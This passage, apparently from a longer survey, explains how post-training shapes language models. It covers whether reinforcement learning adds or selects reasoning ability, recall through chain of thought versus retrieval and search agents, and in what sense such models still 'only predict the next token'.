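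EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as the model, and no number of bits marks the point where elicitation becomes teaching. It applies to supervised fine-tuning, where each example includes an answer to encode. RLVR provides only a reward for each attempt, so EDL would have to be redefined before it could settle whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability or selects it.

### Facts and definitions

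Much of the argument is about how often a model has to succeed before it counts as having an ability. If a base model solves a problem once in 500 attempts and the version trained with reinforcement learning solves it nine times in ten, Yue and colleagues would call this better sampling of an existing ability, while someone who needs a correct answer right away would call it a new ability. Further experiments would not settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept all the same measurements.

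Which meaning is more useful depends on whether a checker is available. A programmer with a reliable set of tests can run a base model 500 times and keep the program that passes, so a rare success has practical value. A patient with a medical question has no such test and needs the first answer to be right. For people assessing dangerous abilities, rare successes matter even without a checker because, as Donoway and colleagues note, someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with little data.

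Other disagreements are about facts. Yue and colleagues and Wen and colleagues differ on how often a base model's rare right answers come from valid reasoning, and experts could settle this by reading a large sample of solutions from the same pair of models. Researchers can also measure whether a model gains more solvable problems from training than it loses. With the standard methods tested so far, it usually loses more. But even ProRL and OLMo 2 solved some problems that their starting models never solved in the same number of attempts, so the claim that RLVR can never go beyond the base model is too strong.

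The largest open question is whether these results hold for larger models and longer tasks. The models in these comparisons have between 1 and 32 billion weights, and most of them trained on short problems with one final answer. A larger base model would produce a greater number of rare successes to reinforce, and tasks with many steps give a model more opportunities to combine existing skills into solutions the base model could not complete.

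## Recall by thinking and retrieval by search

A model may get a factual question wrong because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but failed to recall it. Post-trained models can improve on a direct answer by writing a chain of thought first, which often helps them recall facts already in their weights, or by searching for a document that contains the answer.

### Stored facts that a direct answer misses

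Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but fails to recall. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave it to 13 models, with and without "thinking", which they define as any intermediate text before the answer, whether it comes from trained reasoning or a step-by-step prompt.

A fact counts as encoded if the model can supply it in its original setting. The model reads the article up to the missing name or date, typically about 100 words, and either continues the text or answers a question about the fact. Without thinking, it must be right in more than half of its eight attempts on at least one of these two tasks. A fact counts as known only if the model passes the same threshold on each of four separate questions, asked without the article. Two of these questions follow the order of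 the text and two reverse it.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without thinking and 11 to 12% with thinking. Larger size mainly helped models encode more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion weights cut the share of facts that were not encoded from 85% to 23%, while the share that were encoded but not directly recalled rose to as much as 40%.

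The definitions make this gap look wider, because a fact counts as "encoded" after one success but as "known" only after four. If a model passed each of the four questions for 92% of facts, and its successes were independent, it would count as knowing only 72% of them. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the effect is smaller. Even so, someone who asks a single question in the usual order will see fewer failures than these figures suggest.

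In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not known directly, and at most about 20% of those that were not encoded. If thinking mainly produced better guesses, the two rates should be closer. The gains were also largest where direct recall is weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking added 20 points on facts from rarely visited pages and 11 on facts from popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on questions in the original order, which nearly removed the difference in accuracy between the two orders.

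### Why thinking helps with one-step questions

It isn't obvious what a chain of thought contributes to answering a factual question, such as where a band played its first gig, because the answer can't be calculated. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, using three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions, half of them from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions.

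With reasoning on, the models scored higher on pass@k (the chance that at least one of k answers is right), and the lead often grew with the number of attempts. In RLVR studies the base model usually catches up, but those studies compare models with different weights, whereas here the weights are the same in both conditions. With reasoning, the models recalled facts that they had missed in 100 direct attempts. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and the researchers found no sign that reasoning helped more with the more complex ones.

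To test whether the content of the reasoning matters, researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the model was using the extra passes through its layers. More filler helped only up to a point, and on SimpleQA-Verified accuracy fell beyond about 2,000 tokens. In 2022, adding a row of dots did not improve models' performance on mathematics problems. Reasoning training may have taught newer models to use such tokens, though the tasks also differ.

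Filler never fully matched real reasoning. The real chains rarely contained a derivation, but they often listed facts related to the question. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed only the statements that tied the answer to the question, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k, an effect they call factual priming. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model without reasoning named Jitari Malla. It correctly named Birendra when given the list of earlier kings, but named the seventh king when given filler of the same length. The right name could still appear elsewhere in a list after filtering, which may account for some of the effect.

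The related facts come from the same weights as the answer, and some of them are false. A program with web search checked every fact in the sampled chains:

| Chains of thought | Right answers, SimpleQA-Verified (%) | Right answers, EntityQuestions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All stated facts true | 41.4 | 71.1 |
| At least one false | 26.4 | 32.2 |

Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared chains for the same question. The difference became smaller but remained. This is still a correlation, and a false fact may be a sign that recall is failing rather than the cause of the wrong answer. Keeping only chains whose facts were all true would raise expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. But checking the facts requires search, and a system that can search could look up the answer directly.

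### Training a model to recall

Most reasoning models learned to reason by training on mathematics and code, which may not teach them the best way to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found a small sign of this. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised four reasoning models' scores on factual questions by an average of 0.8 points, but usually didn't help with mathematics.

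The researchers then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on TriviaQA questions with a GRPO-style algorithm. An exact answer earned 1 point, and a longer answer that contained the right one earned half a point. Accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, compared with 63.8% after fine-tuning on the model's own successful reasoning chains. The gain was smaller on Natural Questions, from 30.7% to 34.9%, and the change on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, could be due to chance. The trained model often reached the right answer sooner, but its reasoning did not look better to the researchers.

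Reasoning may not even be necessary for this kind of improvement. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three models to answer at once, with a reward of 1 if a judge model accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training, so the models could not have learned the answers there. These are the percentages correct on Natural Questions:

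| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on reference answers | Fine-tuned on its own right answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 29.5 | 36.7 | 46.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22.8 | 25.4 | 25.3 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.4 | 23.7 | 27.0 | 34.1 |

Taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained model helped only slightly. Some of the improvement may come from learning what kind of answer the dataset expects, but training on one dataset also improved results on others, except SimpleQA.

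Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among test questions the model initially got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those with 9 to 16 right answers in the sample, and 6 to 13% of those with none. With 256 attempts, the untrained models nearly matched the trained ones. Training had therefore mostly made rare right answers likely, as in the mathematics experiments.

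The most useful training questions were those the model had failed to answer correctly in 128 attempts. They made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone gave 83% of the gain from training on all of it. Repeated sampling during training occasionally produced a right answer to one of these questions, and the reward then made that answer more common. When right answers were too rare, as on SimpleQA, the method failed.

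These results fit other evidence that recalling a fact is partly a separate skill from learning it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained small models on a set of invented capitals. Some models saw these capitals in five different formats, and others saw them only as statements. All the models were then taught new capitals as statements. When asked for the new capitals in an unfamiliar format, the models trained on five formats recalled 97.7% of them, while those trained only on statements recalled almost none.

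### Learning one's own mistakes

Rewarding the final answer can also reinforce false statements in the reasoning. Suppose a model writes in its chain of thought that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts this, and then correctly answers a question about the highest mountain. GRPO gives every token in the response the same positive advantage, so the sentence about Arizona also becomes more probable.

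In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models on factual questions and collected false statements from responses that had earned a reward. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and tested the model before and after the update. The models chose the false statement 4.8 percentage points more often afterwards. For false statements from questions outside the training set, the change was 0.2 points.

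Retracted statements had almost the same effect as the others, with a difference of no more than 0.2 points in each model. This makes sense if training raises the probability of both the mistake and the correction that follows it, because a later question may bring out the mistake without the correction. The models also became more likely to generate the false statements, not just to choose them from a list. The effect per statement is small, but between a quarter and just over half of the sentences in these models' reasoning contained a false fact, so the models had many false statements to learn from.

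### Retrieval-augmented generation

Search avoids the problem of recall by putting the fact in the prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard method its name. The paper's system, RAG, works in four steps.

1. A program splits Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A network based on BERT turns each passage z into a vector d(z), and the program stores the vectors in an index.
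2. A second network turns the question x into a vector q(x).
3. The program finds the five or ten passages with the highest products d(z) · q(x). A softmax turns these products into probabilities p(z | x).
4. BART, a model with 400 million weights, reads the question together with each passage and gives a probability to each possible answer y.

The probability of an answer combines the passages:

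p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

with the sum running over the retrieved passages. Training minimises −log p(y | x) for known answers, and nobody has to label the right passage. Suppose two passages each have a probability of 0.5, and the right answer has a probability of 0.8 with the first and 0.1 with the second. The total is 0.45, and the first passage supplies 89% of it. Training then pushes up the first passage's score by 0.89 − 0.5, or 0.39, and pushes the second down by the same amount. The query network thus learns to find passages that make the right answer probable. Lewis and colleagues started from DPR, an existing retriever that had already learned from questions with known answers, so this step only had to refine it.

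These are the percentages of correct answers, with earlier closed-book results for comparison:

| System | Weights | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 with extra training on names and dates | 11 billion | 36.6 | 60.5 |
| GPT-3, several examples | 175 billion | 29.9 | 71.2 |
| RAG | 400 million in the generator | 44.5 | 68.0 |

Access to Wikipedia let a small model compete with one over 400 times its size. The small model's own knowledge still mattered, since on Natural Questions RAG correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. When facts change, developers can replace the index without retraining the model.

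### Models that decide what to look up

RAG searches once, with the user's question as the query. Many questions need several searches, each depending on what the last one found. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. At each step, the model reads a summary of the question, the current page and its earlier actions, then writes a command, such as to run a search, follow a link or quote a passage. When it stops browsing, it writes an answer from the passages it quoted.

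GPT-3 could already read and summarise, but it had not learned the browser's commands, so the OpenAI researchers fine-tuned it on about 6,000 examples of people answering questions with the same browser. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum that asks for simple explanations. The researchers also collected about 21,500 comparisons of answers and used most of them to train a reward model. The best system wrote 64 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Reinforcement learning helped less than choosing among 64 answers. People preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning to the one that was only fine-tuned in 58% of comparisons, compared with 68% for best-of-64.

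Toolformer, which Meta researchers built in 2023, learned when to use tools from the prediction loss alone. A model inserted possible calls to a search engine, a calculator and other tools into ordinary text, and a program ran them. Suppose the text reads "The bakery sold 95 of its 168 buns, or 57%". Inserting a calculator's result of 0.57 just before "57%" sharply lowers the loss on that number, so the program keeps the call. It discards calls that don't help. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the text with the remaining calls. This method suits single calls, but it couldn't teach the model to use one tool's result as input to another, or to read through search results and try a better query.

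Recent search agents learn such sequences by reinforcement learning. *UNIBROWSE* (2026) describes a typical design for questions that involve text and images. The agent writes some reasoning, then either a search query or a request to read a page. When it requests a page, a second model reads the page and returns a summary relevant to the request, which keeps the full text out of the agent's context. The software adds each result to the context, and the agent repeats these steps until it writes an answer. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the agent the format of the actions, and reinforcement learning then improves its choice of actions on questions that require exploration.

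Developers test such agents on BrowseComp, a set of short-answer questions that require persistent searching. Because the live web changes, researchers also use BrowseComp-Plus, which *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) describes as 830 of these questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. People have marked the documents that contain the evidence, so researchers can tell whether an agent that answered wrongly had found the right document.

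*CAFE* (2026) shows how much each training stage added for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on BrowseComp-Plus. The model gave exact answers to 4.4% of the questions before search training, 5.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 6.8% after further training with GRPO. Replacing GRPO with the paper's own method, which gives feedback on the whole sequence of actions, raised this to 7.7%. The total gain was about 27 of the 830 questions, and replacing GRPO accounted for about seven of them. Stronger starting models do far better. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports 64.1% on the original BrowseComp for a model with 27 billion weights, and lists 85.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

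### When memory and sources meet

A model can use its parametric knowledge to fill gaps in a retrieved passage. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this. They gave a model a question and up to ten retrieved facts, none containing the answer, and had it write the missing links. A second model with fixed weights then tried to answer, and the first was rewarded if the answer was right. After further training to answer directly, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.4% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, compared with at most 35.4% after ordinary GRPO. A judge model found that over 80% of the added facts could not be derived from the retrieved ones. The reward doesn't show that the links are true, though, because the model is also rewarded for false links that lead to the right answer.

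Memorised facts can also interfere with the use of retrieved text. If a company changed its chief executive last week, the retrieved article gives the new name, but the model's training favours the old one. Cohen and colleagues' models, trained on text without names, recalled almost nothing but usually did better than ordinary models when given a passage with the answer. This suggests that stored facts can make models worse at using the text. *MemoReason* (2026), however, found an advantage for familiar material. It paired questions about real texts with questions of the same structure about fictitious ones, and models did significantly worse on the fictitious versions, although the context contained all the necessary information. Direct recall of the answer was not the main cause in recent models, so familiar material seems to make the reasoning itself easier.

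Citations should let readers catch such errors, but models also make mistakes in citing. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check the answers of four search chatbots. Citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support their sentence. The products have changed a lot since then, but a study published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025 still found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of answers. Journalists judged about 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the study.

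### Choosing between recall and search

Recalling a stable, well-known fact by thinking usually takes less computation than searching for it. Ma and Hewitt's trained model wrote chains of thought averaging 107 tokens, while WebGPT could take up to 100 browser actions and had to read a new prompt for each one. Thinking can't help with events that happened after the training data ends, because the weights don't contain those facts.

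Recall and search also fail differently. A model that recalls a false fact may build an argument on it, and a reader who sees only the argument has no outside source to check it against. Asking the model to confirm the fact isn't an independent test, because the same weights produce the confirmation. A search can return an outdated or unreliable page, or the model can misread a good one, but a reader can open the page and compare it with what the model wrote.

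A model that can either recall a fact or search for it has to judge when its recall is good enough. Suppose searching leads to the right answer 90% of the time. The model should then search for a minor composer's birthplace, which it recalls correctly 60% of the time, but not for a capital city, which it recalls correctly 99% of the time. Choosing well requires calibrated confidence, because a model will skip useful searches if it is overconfident and run unnecessary ones if it is underconfident. Reinforcement learning can damage this calibration.

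## In what sense a post-trained model still predicts the next token

People often say that a language model "only predicts the next token". This can be a claim about how the model produces text, what it was trained to do, or how it behaves.

Standard models still predict the next token after post-training, in the sense that they generate text by sampling one token at a time. A reasoning model working on a proof does this just as GPT-2 did. This doesn't limit what the text can contain, because by the chain rule, any probability distribution over texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities.

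Base models are trained to predict the next token in existing documents. Reinforcement learning does not train a model to do this, because it has no reference text to match. After reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities set how often it will write each token and are no longer estimates of what comes next in existing documents.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows the difference with an artificial task in which a key usually works, but the rule sometimes changes so that a hammer is needed instead. After the key had failed once under a rule that rarely changed, base models gave the hammer a probability of 22%, close to the ideal estimate. After reinforcement learning, they gave it 10%. If the hammer is right 22% of the time, choosing it 22% of the time succeeds in 66% of cases, while always choosing the key succeeds in 78%. Rewarding success therefore pushes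 the model to choose the key more often, which improves its decisions but makes its probabilities less accurate as estimates.

Whether a post-trained model's behaviour still carries the marks of text statistics is something researchers have to measure.

### Answers that are improbable as text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks where the probability of the answer as text should not matter. One was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Online forums often use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers.

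Only one answer is right, but a model that decodes imperfectly has to weigh several candidates. By Bayes' rule,

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

where the last factor is the answer's probability as ordinary text. In one test, the right answer said that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose the model's decoding favours "chanted" by 10 to 1, but "changed" is 100 times more probable in such a sentence. The model then gives "changed" a probability of 91%. If its decoding favoured "chanted" by 10,000 to 1, it would give the right word 99%.

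To vary the probability of the answers, the researchers took sentences from news articles, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled most of the words. For acronyms, they used common and rare words instead. These are GPT-4's percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51 | 13 |
| Putting reversed words back in order | 97 | 53 |
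| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83 | 28 |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | 83 | 2 |
| Forming a word from initial letters | 76 | 67 |

Encoding and decoding are the same operation in rot-13, because the alphabet has 26 letters and shifting by 13 twice returns the original letter. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and encoded only 21%, where the correct output looks like gibberish.

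*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to five models. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the shift-cipher messages when the shift was 1, 3 or 13, the three most common on the web, but under 3% with any other shift. Some of its wrong answers were famous quotations, including Hamlet's "To be or not to be". When models counted the words in a list, accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten. For four of the five models, accuracy depended more on how common the number is in text than on how large it is.

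These models had already been post-trained, so instruction tuning and RLHF had not removed the effect. The researchers claim only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that models can't do them. Most of their prompts asked for an answer without intermediate steps. They also expect similar effects in any system that learns the statistics of text, so the results are evidence more about the training data than about writing one token at a time.

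### The same tests on reasoning models

OpenAI's o1 was a good test of whether reasoning training removes these effects. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview decoded 92% of messages in the most probable group and 47% in the least probable group. It also used more tokens on improbable answers in all four tasks they tried.

The effect of rare tasks had shrunk much more. o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% from second letters, though the second-letter version took far more tokens. Differences reappeared on harder problems. When all the words in a list began with the same letter, for instance, o1 sorted them more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Writing out steps gives a model stronger evidence for the right answer, but it still generates those steps from probabilities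 learned partly from text.

Evidence on later models comes from different tests, so it doesn't show how far o1's 45-point gap has closed. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found that models' accuracy on a shift of 3, Julius Caesar's cipher, was inconsistent with their accuracy on other shifts. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also did worse on nonsense words than on English. In *CipherBank* (2025), all the models tested, including DeepSeek-R1, made many errors on names in two of the ciphers. These errors fit the Bayesian account, since context rarely helps anyone guess a name, but the benchmark wasn't designed to test that account.

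Text statistics also affect how models answer questions that have no right answer. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that a model asked to pick a random popular butterfly chose the monarch in 93% of 30 rewordings of the request. Its preference for 42 as a random number did not persist when the request was reworded. Preferences that persisted were much more likely to match the pretrained model's top answer, and they were harder to remove by further training.

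The reward can carry these statistics too, because developers usually build reward models from language models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten reward models score single words as answers to questions about the best, greatest and worst thing. All ten models tended to give more common words higher scores on the "best" question, as did eight on "greatest" and seven on "worst". After an adjustment for positive words being more common in English, the numbers were two, five and eight.

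### Whether errors must compound

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argues that writing one token at a time dooms long answers. As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) states the argument, if each token has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that an answer of n tokens is right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, an answer of 200 tokens is right only 13% of the time.

The formula needs every token to have the same error rate whatever came before it. It also assumes that one wrong token spoils the answer for good. Neither has to be true. A proof can go on in several valid ways, and a model that has written a false step can write a correction. Suppose that a solution goes wrong with a probability of 0.01 at each token, and that a solution that has gone wrong gets back on track with a probability of 0.05 at each token. The probability that it is on track then settles at

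0.05 / (0.01 + 0.05) = 83%

however long it gets. Without corrections, it would be about two in a billion after 2,000 tokens.

The results of reasoning models are hard to reconcile with a high rate of fatal errors. R1-Zero, for example, solved 71% of the AIME problems with solutions thousands of tokens long. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, the formula would require an error rate of about one token in 15,000. Such models either make very few errors or recover from many of them.

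Errors can also make later errors more likely, which makes the outcome worse than the formula predicts. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that models predicted the last digit of a long product better when the earlier digits in the context were correct, although the last digit doesn't depend on them. One possible explanation in the paper is that wrong digits make the text look like faulty arithmetic, so the model continues with more faulty arithmetic. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches how this effect could grow. If the first step fails with probability q and earlier errors add to the risk in proportion to a constant c, step t fails with a probability of about q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. With q = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the probability of failure reaches about 6% at step 20. The paper did not fit these constants to any model.

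A language model can retract an early error in a later sentence, so much depends on how well it corrects itself. The wrong tokens do stay in the context, and *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) repeats the complaint that a model cannot roll back such an error. Reasoning models often begin a retraction with "Wait", and *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traced this habit to training text that contained reasoning. Reinforcement learning applied directly to Qwen2.5-7B, which did not use the word this way, never produced the habit. In Phi-4, reinforcement learning raised the word's frequency from 1.56 to 2.58 per thousand tokens, but in another model it removed the word completely.

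*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) replaced a small share of a base model's tokens with those that its reinforcement-trained version preferred. On 120 AIME problems, with the fewest attempts, this hybrid scored 19.0% in one comparison and 27.2% in another, close to the trained models' 19.8% and 28.3%. Adding "Wait" by a fixed rule did not reproduce the gain. The gain depended on which words were substituted and where, and many of the useful substitutions had nothing to do with checking.

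Models also sometimes change approach without any sign of trouble. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined mathematics solutions by two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, and found that they changed approach no more often when their probabilities showed more uncertainty. Self-correction does happen, so LeCun's formula does not hold, but at least in small models it is not a dependable response to error.

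### A path that next-token training fails to find

LeCun's argument concerns errors a model makes while writing. Under this argument, the model may still have learned good predictions, and if so, a program that checks the steps and backtracks could correct the errors. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task where next-token training doesn't produce good predictions.

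The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several separate arms lead out from a central node. The prompt lists the connections in random order, then gives the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. The model must write the nodes from the centre to the goal. Suppose the centre is node 7 and there are two arms, 7–12–40–3 and 7–25–61–88. If the goal is 88, the answer is 7, 25, 61, 88.

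The only difficult choice is which arm to enter. A person would start at 88 and trace the connections back to 7. During training, however, the model is given the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each new one. To predict 61 after 25, it only has to find the connection that starts at 25 and copy the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's movements.

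Once the model has learned this shortcut, it learns nothing about planning from the later nodes. It can learn planning only from the first step out of the centre, and predicting that step correctly requires the whole backward trace. If the trace has l stages with m possible operations at each, the model has to find one combination out of mˡ, and an almost correct combination gives no better predictions than a wrong one.

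The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 graphs of one shape, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs they did no better than choosing an arm at random, which is right about 20% of the time with five arms. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 did not help. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, as expected if they had learned the shortcut.

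Two changes to the training helped:

- **Reversing the answer.** The model writes the path from the goal back to the centre, so that each node has only one possible predecessor. Even models trained from scratch then learned the task.
- **Teacherless training.** A meaningless placeholder replaces the earlier answer tokens in the input, and the model has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This removes the shortcut. It worked on some of the easier graphs, but usually the models could not even fit the training data.

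The success of reversal shows that the network can represent the solution and that ordinary training can find it if the text comes in a helpful order. Much human writing does not, because writers plan first and publish only the result. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels might learn to resolve plots without learning to prepare the resolution, though they did not test this.

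The limit is less severe for a reasoning model, since it can trace the path backwards in its chain of thought before answering. Reinforcement learning also doesn't give the model the correct earlier tokens, so the model can't copy from them. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce a backward trace if the model sometimes produces one.

### Stochastic parrots, and the replies

The best-known form of the "only predicts" claim is about meaning. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as stitching together pieces of language "according to probabilistic information about how they combine, but without any reference to meaning". The paper argues that language pairs forms with meanings, and that a model trained only on text has access only to the forms. On this view, readers find the output coherent because people attribute meaning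 to any fluent text. Most of the paper is about harms, such as environmental costs and biases absorbed from web text, and those concerns don't depend on its view of meaning.

A model that outputs one token at a time can still choose a word several tokens ahead and write toward it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

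This is consistent with the path-finding result. The words in the middle of a line of verse give clues about the rhyme to come, so anticipating the rhyme improves many predictions, whereas looking ahead in the star graph improves only one. The couplet shows that a model can plan while writing one token at a time, but not how far ahead it can plan. The researchers also reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

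Other researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. They found a representation of the board inside it, and when they changed that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. Learning to predict sequences can therefore produce a model of whatever generated them. However, a list of moves fully determines an Othello game, whereas a description of a rabbit leaves out most of what there is to know about rabbits. Bender and colleagues could accept both findings and still deny that the model's words refer to anything.

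The other reply is that models solve problems that do not appear in their training text. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. The first results supported the sceptics' view, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard software of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, according to the Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

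Such scores are strong evidence that models do more than recombine passages they have read. They are weaker evidence about what text prediction can achieve, because GPT-6 Astra also went through post-training, and developers can train models on similar games. The scores also don't settle the question of meaning. Bender and colleagues were writing about models trained only on text, whereas a model rewarded for passing tests has had feedback from something outside the text. Under some theories of meaning, that kind of contact with the world is enough for words to refer to things, while other theories require perception or an intention to communicate.
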